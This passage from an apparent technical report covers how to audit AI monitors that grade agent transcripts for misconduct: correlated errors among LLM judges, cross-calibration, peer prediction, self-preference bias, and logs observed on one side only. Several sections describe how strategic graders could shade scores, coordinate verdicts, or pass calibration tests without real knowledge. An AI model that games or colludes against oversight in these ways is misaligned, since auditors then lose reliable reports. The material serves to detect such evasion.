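The two pools must have clearly different proportions of true cases. If 50% of one pool and 40% of the other were true, A's flag rates would differ by only 7 percentage points instead of 28. The solution divides by this difference, so sampling errors would affect the result about four times as much. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the same warning about two annotators whose groups have similar proportions of true cases.

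A third grader can replace the second pool, since three graders on one pool give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a simpler model with one reliability figure per LLM, and finds that three LLMs are enough if their errors are independent and none performs at chance level.

Ranking AI agents by how often they misbehave requires fewer assumptions than estimating the rates themselves. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, assume that a judge has the same error rates for every system it judges. If the judge chooses between two verdicts, the system it flags more often is then the one that misbehaves more often, as long as the judge flags cases with misbehaviour more often than cases without it.

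With three or more score levels, even the ranking of two systems can be impossible to determine. Suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 20%, 60% and 20% of system X's answers, and to 30%, 35% and 35% of system Y's. If the judge is always right, Y is better, with an average of 2.05 against 2.00. But if the judge gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other errors, X is better, with a true average of 2.20 against 2.17.

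### How shared errors break the estimates

Two graders that read the same misleading transcript are likely to make the same mistake, which undermines the independence that latent-class estimates rely on. For example, if two graders both flag a case whenever the same signal, right 70% of the time, points to misconduct, their verdicts always match. In pools where 50% and 10% of cases involve misconduct, they flag 50% and 34%. The two-pool equations then imply that both graders are perfect and that 34% of cases in the second pool involve misconduct. These estimates fit the counts exactly, and they would fit just as well if the graders had coordinated their verdicts.

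Less extreme sharing also distorts the results. In the earlier example, suppose that shared errors increase how often both graders flag a case by 4 percentage points and how often both pass it by 4 points, among true and false cases alike. Each grader's own error rates stay the same.

| | True value | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| True cases that A flags | 80% | 87% |
| False cases that A flags | 10% | 3% |
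| True cases that B flags | 70% | 75% |
| False cases that B flags | 20% | 15% |
| True cases in pool 1 | 50% | 50% |
| True cases in pool 2 | 10% | 17% |

Both graders look better than they are. More pools would not reveal the problem, because these shared errors increase *c<sub>k</sub>* by the same amount in every pool. The increase becomes part of the estimate of *sf*, so the wrong estimates still fit perfectly.

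An auditor who knows the outcomes of some cases can easily check whether two graders' errors are independent given the truth. If they are, the correlation between the graders' verdicts equals the product of their correlations with the outcome. Two graders whose verdicts each correlate at 0.2 with the outcome should therefore correlate at only 0.04 with each other.

### Correlated errors between LLM graders

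*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a case in which two AI graders' errors were far from independent. Dooskin and colleagues work at Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors and record which does better. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the winners of 159 past tests from screenshots. The models' choices had a kappa of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.21 and 0.18 with the recorded winners. Kappa is close to the correlation when graders choose each answer about equally often, so independent errors would have produced a kappa of roughly 0.04 (0.21 × 0.18) between the models. Choices made by the same model under two different prompts had a kappa of 0.88 with each other and about 0.2 with the winners.

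Many of the tests did not reach statistical significance, so some of the recorded winners may be wrong. This probably doesn't explain the gap, since Flash's kappa was only 0.12 on the 78 tests that were significant, though that estimate is imprecise. Dooskin suggests that the models share beliefs about what makes a page sell. Fifteen human practitioners showed the same pattern on 50 tests, where their average kappa was 0.53 with each other and −0.03 with the winners. The paper classifies the comparison between judges as exploratory, and it comes from a company studying its own product.

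Repeating the runs would not have exposed the errors. On 31 tests, Flash's repeated votes were unanimous in two separate runs, and Flash picked the same winner in both runs every time. In the later run, 76% of the unanimous choices were right, but always picking the new version of the page would have been right 94% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a larger panel. If the errors of *k* judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine LLM judges with an average correlation of 0.391 were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes were worth about two, but he used the correlation between votes, which would also be high among perfect judges.

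Correlated errors also weaken the disagreement bound. Suppose two graders each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of cases and disagree on 18%, so at least one of them must have an error rate of 9% or more. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, they are both wrong on 4.5% of cases and disagree on only 11%. The bound then falls to 5.5%, which makes the graders look more reliable even though each still errs on 10% of cases.

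### Modelling the dependence

Some recent methods estimate the dependence between judges along with their error rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics that gives each pair of judges a coupling, a number that measures how much they tend to vote together beyond what the truth explains. In the simpler version, the couplings are the same for true and false cases, and the best decision rule is still a weighted vote.

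In the fuller version, the couplings can depend on the truth, so agreement itself can be evidence. Suppose every judge votes yes half the time whether or not the event is true, but the judges tend to vote together only when it is true. A single vote then gives no information about the event, and methods that assume independence can't extract any from all the votes combined. But with enough judges, a nearly unanimous vote, whether yes or no, shows that the event is true.

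Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted these models to the votes of ten LLM judges without using the correct labels, then compared the resulting decisions with the labels.

| Task | Couplings depend on the truth | Same couplings throughout | Weighted vote assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 91.2% | 89.9% | 82.0% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 79.2% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
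| Accuracy of a summary | 80.1% | 80.6% | 73.7% |

These experiments used three to ten graders. With two graders and one pool, there are already more unknowns than frequencies, and a coupling adds at least one more unknown. An auditor with only two graders therefore can't apply the method to their verdicts alone.

Choosing monitors from different developers may reduce shared errors but probably won't eliminate them. For toxicity, Balasubramanian and colleagues found average couplings of 0.441 to 0.572 between models from the same developer and 0.296 between models from different developers. The gap was much smaller for relevance, with couplings of 0.397 to 0.475 within developers and 0.375 between them. They write in their poster that couplings are consistently higher within a developer's models, but they also report a coupling of 0.098 between the two DeepSeek models on summaries, below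 the 0.111 between developers.

Checking a random sample of the cases on which the graders agree is more reliable. Suppose two graders disagree on 12% of cases, and an auditor who investigates 100 of the agreed cases finds that both graders were wrong on 6. They are then wrong together on about 6% of the other 88%, or 5.3% of all cases, with a standard error of about two percentage points. With two possible verdicts, their average error rate is half the disagreement rate plus this shared error rate, or about 11%. Investigating only the disagreements would show which grader is right more often when they differ, but it would miss every error they share.

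## Graders that report strategically

A strategic grader picks its scores for their effect, so they may differ from what it believes. It may shade its scores, for example by reporting 0.5 instead of the 0.7 it believes in order to help a model it favours. It may disagree on purpose, perhaps to make another monitor look unreliable. Two graders may also coordinate so that their scores match even when their beliefs differ. Shading and deliberate disagreement usually add to the differences between scores in a log, while coordination removes differences that might have prompted an investigation. A grader doesn't need a plan to behave in these ways, since training that rewards agreement could also produce coordinated scores.

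### Why scores alone cannot establish honesty

In the two-signal example, grader A sees only the transcript and grader B sees only the notes. If both are honest, they give the same score on 58% of cases. Suppose instead that B reads nothing, copies A's scores and reverses 42% of them at random. The pairs of scores then have the same distribution, so no test on the scores can distinguish this grader from an honest one that reads the notes.

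Other dishonest reports can pass in the same way. Graders pass every test of feasibility as long as their scores follow a distribution that honest graders could have produced. If a grader lowers all its scores by 0.1, the auditor can detect the gap between the two averages, but the grader can close that gap by raising its scores on some cases.

Two graders can pass the tests most easily by always giving the same score. Their averages then match, and their log-odds fall on a line with a slope of one. Their scores are also feasible, because the event could be true in a share *x* of the cases that both score *x*. The graders would pass even if they took their scores from the same random-number generator. To detect such coordination, the auditor needs outcomes or some control over what the graders see.

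### Cross-calibration

An auditor who knows the outcomes can check whether each grader is calibrated on the cases where the other gave a particular score. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) call this cross-calibration in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*. In their example, one forecaster repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise while another gives 30%, so at least one must be wrong over those periods.

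The test has four steps.

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and note the interval that contains each grader's score.
2. Group the cases by the pair of intervals.
3. In each group, compute the share of cases in which the event was true.
4. Fail a grader if, in any group, this share lies outside the grader's interval by more than sampling error can explain.

Sampling error disappears in the endless sequence of forecasts that Feinberg and Stewart study, but it matters a great deal in a real log. With ten intervals per grader, a log of 1,000 cases splits into 100 groups averaging only ten cases each. The auditor may need wider intervals and should correct for testing many groups. If the graders use only a few values, grouping by exact scores is simpler.

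Cross-calibration can detect shading that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose two graders score 1,000 cases using the same transcript signal, which is right 70% of the time. A reports honestly. B reports 0.3 instead of 0.7 on 50 transcripts from a model it favours, and 0.7 instead of 0.3 on 50 others to keep its average at 0.5. Among the 500 cases that B scores 0.7, the event is true in about 66%, which is less than two standard errors from 70%. But in the 50 cases that B scores 0.7 and A scores 0.3, the event is true in only about 30%, which is more than six standard errors below B's score.

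Outcomes also distinguish the contrarian from the honest reader of the notes.

| A's score | B's score | Share of cases | True cases if B honestly reads the notes | True cases if B reverses A at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 29% | 84.5% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 29% | 15.5% | 30% |

If B reverses scores at random, A passes in every group and B fails in two of them. But if B honestly reads the notes, both graders fail in every group. For example, when A gives 0.7 and B gives 0.3, the event occurs half the time, so neither score is right for that group. A failure therefore does not prove that either grader reported strategically, because the two may have had different information.

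Ordinary calibration helps separate these explanations. The honest reader of the notes is calibrated when tested alone, but the contrarian is not, because the event is true in only 53% of the cases it scores 0.7. If B sees both the transcript and the notes, B passes cross-calibration and A fails, even though A is honest and calibrated when tested alone.

### What cross-calibration guarantees

Feinberg and Stewart's main guarantee is for a "true expert", a forecaster that knows the actual probability of the event in each period given all past outcomes. Such a forecaster passes with probability one, whatever strategies the other forecasters use. The others are uninformed, so their forecasts add nothing to what the true expert knows. In the example, by contrast, each of the two honest graders has a signal that the other lacks.

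An uninformed forecaster tested alongside a true expert will usually fail. Both can pass only if they name the same or neighbouring intervals in all but finitely many periods, so the uninformed forecaster would have to stay close to the truth in all those periods. Feinberg and Stewart prove that, whatever strategy the uninformed forecaster uses, it fails with probability one except on a small set of true processes.

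"Small" here means category one in the topological sense, that is, a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Such a set can still have a high probability. Feinberg and Stewart show, for example, that the outcome sequences on which a given forecasting rule is calibrated form a category one set, yet this set has probability one if the rule matches the true process. The theorem therefore gives an auditor neither a numerical error rate nor a uniform limit on how many cases are needed before an uninformed forecaster fails.

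When no true expert is present, an uninformed forecaster that knows the others' strategies can always pass. To stop several from passing together, Feinberg and Stewart use a strict version of the test, whose intervals do not overlap even at their boundaries. Whatever strategies the uninformed forecasters choose, no two of them have a positive probability of passing together, except on a category one set of outcome sequences. However, the strict test can fail a true expert when the true probability rises towards a boundary without reaching it, because the long-run frequency then equals the boundary, which belongs to the next interval.

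These results hold only if the uninformed forecasters randomise independently. If they can correlate their forecasts, they can act as one forecaster and all pass. Two copies of a model that share a random seed could correlate their forecasts without communicating, so an auditor should give each grader its own seed.

### Passing a test without any knowledge

A single forecaster can also defeat many tests. In 1998, Foster and Vohra constructed a randomised forecasting method that passes the ordinary calibration test on every sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the process that generates them. Olszewski's survey *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) describes many such results, in which an agent that knows only the test can pass it by forecasting strategically.

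*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives a simple example. An auditor has a benchmark that assigns some probability to every possible sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes. A forecaster passes if its forecast gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. An uninformed forecaster can pick one of the 1,024 sequences at random, declare it impossible, and spread that sequence's benchmark probability over all the others. Every other sequence is then more likely under the forecast than under the benchmark. The forecaster fails only if the sequence it ruled out occurs, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

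The general result applies to any test that decides after a finite number of observations. If the test accepts the true forecast with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true process is, then an uninformed forecaster has a strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew the process could pass with this probability by reporting it truthfully. A minimax theorem then implies that some random mixture of forecasts achieves the same guarantee against every process.

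Some tests escape this result. Olszewski and Sandroni show in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (2008) that such tests must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), they construct a test that rarely rejects the true process and that no uninformed forecaster can be sure of passing. By the general result, this test cannot always reach a decision in finite time.

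These strategies depend on feedback, because the forecaster bases each forecast on the outcomes so far. A grader that scores a whole batch before learning any outcomes can't do this. To guarantee calibration, its scores would have to be calibrated both on a log where the event is always true and on one where it never is, which is impossible. The auditor should therefore withhold outcomes until all the scores are in. Even then, a grader that knows the overall rate of misconduct can pass an ordinary calibration test by stating that rate every time.

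The auditor can also rule out some processes in advance. Pomatto calls the set of remaining processes a paradigm. A paradigm is testable if there is a finite test that rarely rejects an informed forecaster and that every uninformed strategy will probably fail under at least one process in the paradigm. Pomatto proves that a paradigm is testable exactly when some weighted average of its processes, or of limits of such processes, can be made almost perfectly distinguishable from each process in it. The auditor uses this average as a benchmark, and a forecaster passes if its forecast assigned the actual outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did.

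For example, suppose the auditor knows that the event occurs independently in each of 1,000 cases, at the same unknown rate. Averaging equally over all possible rates gives a benchmark under which the event is equally likely to occur in any number of cases from 0 to 1,000. A forecaster that announces a rate of 0.5 passes if the event occurs in 460 to 540 cases. This happens about 99% of the time if the rate is 0.5, but only about 8% of the time under the benchmark, and no other announced rate has a higher chance of passing under the benchmark. An uninformed forecaster therefore cannot guarantee itself more than about an 8% chance of passing, even if it chooses the rate at random.

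Pomatto shows that for any sample size and false-alarm rate, some likelihood-ratio test of this kind, with suitable thresholds, is at least as hard to manipulate as any other test. The auditor still has to choose the right paradigm, because the test will reject an informed forecaster whose correct forecast lies outside that paradigm. When agents and tasks change, their transcripts are unlikely to follow a process as simple as the one in the example.

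### Peer prediction

If outcomes never become known, a developer can instead reward graders so that honesty is worthwhile. Peer prediction rewards a grader for reports that help to predict another grader's reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the original version, in which each rater reports a signal. The system uses the signal to predict another rater's report, then rewards the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is. It measures accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to the prediction that matches the true probabilities.

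In the two-signal example, if A's signal points to misconduct, B's also does with probability 0.58. Suppose each grader reports its signal, and A's reward is the logarithm of the probability the system assigned to B's actual report, given A's report.

| What the graders do | A's average payment |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | −0.680 |
| A reverses its signal while B is honest | −0.732 |
| Both always report misconduct | −0.545 |

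If one grader reports honestly, the other does best by reporting honestly too, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for both to always report misconduct, and in this example that equilibrium has a higher payoff. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note that truth-telling typically does not have the highest expected payoff in peer prediction, and modify the method so that it does. The problem also arises in prediction markets that settle on traders' later reports when the outcome cannot be verified. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that such a market always has an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same uninformative report.

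A common remedy uses many cases, rewarding graders for agreeing on the same case and subtracting a penalty for how often their reports would match across different cases. In the example, honest graders agree on 58% of shared cases and would match on 50% of unrelated ones, so their reward is 0.08. Graders that always report misconduct match every time in both comparisons, so their reward is zero. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this approach to more than two signals with a mechanism in which no equilibrium gives a higher reward than truthful reporting.

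Relabelling remains a problem because both graders also earn 0.08 if they always report the opposite of their signals. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves for a large class of mechanisms that truth-telling cannot earn strictly more than all such relabellings when the mechanism does not know the graders' common prior.

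Coordinated graders can score higher still by basing their reports on an irrelevant feature of the transcripts. If both flag every transcript with an odd number of lines, their reports always match on the same transcript and match about half the time on unrelated ones, so they score 0.5. The guarantees do not cover this case because they assume that graders' reports depend only on their signals about the event. If the auditor had outcomes, it would find that misconduct is no more common in the flagged transcripts than in the rest. Otherwise, it could add a blank line to some transcripts and run both graders on them again, and both verdicts would reverse.

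A monitor may have a detailed estimate of risk but report only flag or pass. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that current mechanisms have problems when graders' signals are more detailed than their reports. It suggests collecting a report with more levels, such as low, medium and high, and converting it to a verdict afterwards.

Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to language models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that models' reports are independent given the truth, on the grounds that the models run separately. Running models separately does not ensure this independence, since LLM judges often make the same mistakes without communicating.

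In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a third model, called the expert, to score answers. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. When all the models share a prior, honest answers and honest probability estimates form an equilibrium in which each model's reward is at least as high as in any other equilibrium.

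When priors differ, Qiu and colleagues prove approximate honesty only for a large pool of models whose priors come from one distribution. Suppose there are two possible answers, the models' probabilities for an answer differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and one answer changes the probability of another by at most the same factor. By their formula, about 1,300 answering models and as many experts are then enough to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't help an auditor who has only two graders.

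Their experiments are more encouraging. An expert with 0.135 billion parameters supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, and the model recovered most of its lost truthfulness. LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well even at size ratios above 100. But peer-prediction scores affect a model only through training, or when it reasons about its score as it answers. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to training honest graders than to auditing an existing log.

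### Favouritism towards related models

An auditor has more reason to suspect shading when a grader judges its own work or a related model's. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of the effects were small, but so were the gaps between the models being judged.

Favouritism is hard to measure mainly because a judge from a strong model family may prefer that family's answers simply because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose between answers from every pair of families. They collected 9,312 judgements, and no judge evaluated its own answers. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, rather than comparing each judge's support for its own family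 with its support for the others.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Gap between judges | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

Compared with the other judges, Qwen and Yi favoured their own model families by the same amount, and blind human judgements of quality did not explain this preference. On the obvious measure, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks neutral because their answers differ in quality. These are older models, so the figures may not apply to current graders, but the method does.

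Familiarity with the text may explain part of the effect. On average, judges gave each token in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they do not claim that familiarity caused the effect.

A judge that cannot tell which answer is right may guess and choose its own wrong answer over a correct one, which can also look like favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore repeated the comparison with another model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the judge's own, and counted only the difference as self-preference. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% probability of being better than the correct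 ones, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 7.6 points less than it gave other models'.

With this control, about half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost statistical significance. Their introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but their abstract appears to use the same figure for the part that remains significant. Because of this discrepancy, the share of findings that stayed significant is the safer figure to rely on.

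### Hiding the author

To test whether a grader's scores depend on who wrote an output, the auditor can have the grader score each output under three conditions: with no author label, labelled as the grader's own work, and labelled as another model's. If the label causes the gap in scores, the gap should disappear when the label is removed and follow the label when the auditor switches it. If only one of two graders normally sees authors' names, the name is a hidden input.

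*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models wrote none of the text themselves, so judges could not recognise an author's style. The same ten models then rated the choices from 1 to 7.

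Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own choices higher than other models' choices on average, but this mostly reflected quality. For example, Kimi K2.6 gave its own choices 4.88 and those of other models 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices highly. After adjusting for quality and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges that barely varied their scores, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, they still estimated 0.18 points using a simple statistical model, but found no significant effect when they let the bias vary between judges.

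The same choices scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, while which model had actually made them had no significant effect. Compared with its scores for unlabelled choices, Claude Opus 4.7 gave scores 0.28 higher when choices were labelled as its own and about the same when they were labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 gave about the same scores when choices were labelled as its own and scores 0.34 lower when they were labelled as another model's. An auditor could not tell these two patterns apart without the unlabelled condition.

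The effect was smaller but still appeared when the judges rated research proposals from 1 to 10. The judge's own label raised overall scores by 0.20 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the direction of the effect can depend on the question.

Removing a name does not always hide the author, because a judge may recognise its own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied cases in which the judge's own answer to a reading question was wrong and a competitor's was right. Judges were more likely to prefer their wrong answers when they recognised them as their own (correlation 0.63). Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference. The same edits had less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, so a loss of quality was not the main reason for the drop.

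Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With the difference in style gone, the judges seemed to choose the answer they agreed with. So if a gap remains after the auditor hides who wrote each answer, it may come from the grader repeating, when it judges, a mistake it made in its own answer.

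An auditor can have a third model rewrite all the outputs in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals. The auditor can then separate favouritism from shared mistakes by using cases with known answers and comparing how often the grader accepts its own wrong answer with how often it accepts the same wrong answer from another model.

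## When only one side is observed

Most of the tests so far need both graders' judgements on every case, and some also need every outcome. Monitoring logs are rarely that complete. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor that reads the records of OpenAI's coding agents after each session and sends suspicious ones to people for review. Unless the reviewers also check unflagged cases, they learn outcomes only for flagged ones. A developer may also save money by running a second, more expensive grader only on cases the first one flagged. This one-sided observation does more harm than losing cases at random, because the graders' own judgements determine which data are missing.

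### Scores from only one grader

If the log contains only grader A's scores, no pattern in them can refute a shared prior. This follows from the Splitting Lemma, whose proof constructs a signal for any set of scores that average to the prior. Suppose A scored 1,000 cases as follows.

| Score | Cases | True cases if A is calibrated | False cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 320 |
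| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 490 |

The average score is 0.18, so suppose the event is true with probability 0.18. If it is true, A sees a card marked 0.9, 0.2 or 0.02 with probability 90/180, 80/180 or 10/180. If it is false, the probabilities are 10/820, 320/820 and 490/820. By Bayes' rule, A's posterior after seeing the card marked 0.9 is 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9, and the posteriors for the other two cards also match their marks.

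Grader B, whose scores are missing, could have seen the same cards and given the same scores, or it could have had a different prior and read different documents. Comparing A's average with its declared prior gives no information about B.

Having both graders' scores without case identifiers helps only a little. If the two average scores are equal, the auditor can construct a signal for each grader in this way and draw the two signals independently given the outcome. Both graders are then calibrated to the same prior, so score histograms with equal averages cannot rule out a shared prior.

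One grader can still give several scores for each case, for example from the transcript, the notes and both. Any two of these must satisfy the same feasibility condition as two graders' scores. Arieli and colleagues cite a result that no simple condition determines whether a whole family of such scores is possible. Some tests for hidden inputs also need only one grader. The auditor can rerun A on the recorded inputs or, if outcomes are available, apply ExpertTest to A's judgements.

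### A second grader that reads only flagged cases

Suppose a cheap grader A reads every transcript and an expensive grader B reads only those that A flags. Nesting then holds automatically, so the auditor cannot test it. McNemar's test is useless too, since every discordant case is one that A flagged and B passed.

The auditor can still test whether B saw everything that A saw. A's score alone determines which cases reach B, so at each score *x* above A's threshold, a better-informed B should average *x*. The reverse check, whether A saw everything that B saw, produces false alarms. In the two-signal example, suppose A reads the transcript and the notes and flags only the cases it scores 0.845, while B reads only the transcript and scores all of these cases 0.7. Over the whole pool, A would average 0.7 on the cases that B scores 0.7, but in this log A averages 0.845, because the cases it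 scored 0.5 never reached B.

Regression to the mean also biases the comparison, because noise can push a case's score over A's threshold. Suppose noise makes up a fifth of the variance in A's log-odds, as in the earlier regression example. If flagged cases average 5 above A's overall mean in log-odds, about 1 of that 5 is noise. B will then seem more cautious than A even if both respond to the evidence in exactly the same way. As with selective reruns, using new scores from A on the flagged cases corrects this.

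The feasibility condition can reject a shared prior only if no way of filling in B's missing scores satisfies it. Suppose A flags 5% of all cases and scores each of them 0.9, while B scores each of them 0.01. If A is calibrated, the event is true in 90% of the flagged cases, which is 4.5% of all cases. If B is calibrated, the event is true in only 1% of the cases that B scores 0.01. Even if B gave that score to every case, the event would be true in only 1% of all cases. This is less than 4.5%, so the graders can't both be calibrated to one prior.

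The contradiction disappears if A flags less than about 1.1% of cases, because 90% of 1.1% is 1%. Suppose A flags 1% of cases. B might score every case 0.01 because it knows nothing beyond the prior, and the event might be true in exactly 1% of the pool. A would have flagged nine tenths of the true cases and could score the unflagged cases about 0.001, so both graders would be calibrated.

More generally, if A gives its flagged cases a score of *a* and B gives them a lower score *b*, the log is inconsistent with a shared prior only when A flags more than a share *b*/*a* of the pool. With *a* = 0.9, the limit is 11% for *b* = 0.1 and 56% for *b* = 0.5, so moderate disagreements can't rule out a shared prior when flags are rare. The auditor also has to allow for sampling error. At the 1.1% limit, a log of 1,000 cases should contain about 11 flagged cases, and the auditor would need at least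 18 to reject a shared prior at the 5% level.

The test can be much stronger if it also uses A's scores on the cases A passed. Suppose A scores its flagged cases 0.6 and B scores them 0.99. A's scores imply that 40% of the flagged cases are false, while B's imply that only 1% of all the cases it scores 0.99 are false. Without A's scores on the passed cases, the test rejects a shared prior only if A flags more than 2.5% of cases. At 2.5%, the scores are consistent with a shared prior only if B scores every case in the pool 0.99. If A's scores on the passed cases average 0.02, too few cases are true for that, and the limit falls to about 0.05%.

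A linear program can check every way of filling in the gaps. For each score *a<sub>i</sub>* that A gave to passed cases, the unknowns are *n<sub>ij</sub>*, the number of those cases that B would have scored *b<sub>j</sub>*, and *t<sub>ij</sub>*, the number of true cases among them. For flagged cases, *n<sub>ij</sub>* is already in the log. The constraints are

- 0 ≤ *t<sub>ij</sub>* ≤ *n<sub>ij</sub>* for every pair of scores,
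- Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *n<sub>ij</sub>* = the number of cases that A scored *a<sub>i</sub>*,
- Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *t<sub>ij</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *n<sub>ij</sub>* for every score of A,
- Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t<sub>ij</sub>* = *b<sub>j</sub>* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *n<sub>ij</sub>* for every score of B.

The program uses counts of true cases because multiplying an unknown probability by an unknown number of cases would not be linear.

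All this assumes that B scores each transcript as if it came from the whole pool. If B's prompt includes the fact that A flagged the case, the flag is part of B's information too, and both graders know this. The agreement theorem then requires their average scores over the flagged cases to be equal. Averages of 0.9 and 0.01 would rule out a shared prior, however few cases A flagged. The auditor therefore needs B's exact prompt before choosing a test.

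### What a second test can show in medicine

Medical screening often works in the same way, with a second test only for people who test positive on the first. *Methods for Assessing Improvement in Specificity* measures what the second test adds using relative rates, which compare the combination of tests with the first test alone. Suppose A flags 200 transcripts, and reviewers find that 50 of the flags are correct and 150 are false alarms. If B also flags 45 of the correct ones and 30 of the false alarms, requiring both flags keeps 90% of A's correct flags and only 20% of its false alarms. The 90% could overstate B's true-positive rate, the share of all true cases it would flag, because the true cases that A catches may be unusually easy.

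Sending the second test only the cases that the first did not flag creates a different bias. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examines this design when investigators count only the disease that the tests or later follow-up detect. Suppose 100 cases have the disease, A flags 60 of them, and B reads the rest and flags 20. If follow-up misses the other 20, A appears to have caught 60 of 80, or 75%, and B appears to have caught everything that A missed. The correct figures are 60% for A and 50% for B.

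Randomising which grader goes first is a better design when running both on every case would cost too much. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) studies this design, in which only people who test positive on the first test get the second test and a definitive diagnosis. Suppose A goes first on a random half of the pool and flags 40 true cases, of which B then flags 35, or 87.5%. B goes first on the other half and flags 50 true cases, of which A then flags 35, or 70%. The ratio of A's true-positive rate to B's is 70/87.5 = 0.8. This method still works if one half contains more true cases, because each percentage uses only the true cases found in its own half.

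Randomising which grader goes first also makes nesting testable again. The half in which A goes first reveals cases that only A flags, and the other half reveals cases that only B flags. If both groups are larger than run noise would produce, the graders do not share a ranking.

When events are rare, the choice of test can affect the false alarm rate. In simulations by van de Ven and colleagues with 1% of people diseased and 5,000 people in each group, a simple test based on the estimated ratio and its standard error gave false alarms up to 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A score test and a likelihood-ratio test avoided this excess.

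### Outcomes known only for flagged cases

Suppose both graders read the same 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers investigate every transcript that either of them flags. A flagged 40 true cases and B flagged 50, including 35 that both flagged. The reviewers therefore know of 55 true cases, but they don't know how many both graders missed.

| True cases that both graders missed | A's true-positive rate | B's true-positive rate | Ratio |
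|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 91% | 0.8 |
| 45 | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 445 | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |

The unknown total is the denominator of both rates, so it cancels from their ratio. The difference between the rates does depend on the total, falling from 18 percentage points in the first row to 2 in the last. The denominator also cancels for false alarms, so if A flagged 60 false cases and B flagged 30, A's false-positive rate is twice B's. When true cases are rare, the false-positive rates themselves are nearly determined. If at most 500 of the 10,000 cases are true, A's false-positive rate is between 0.60% and 0.63%.

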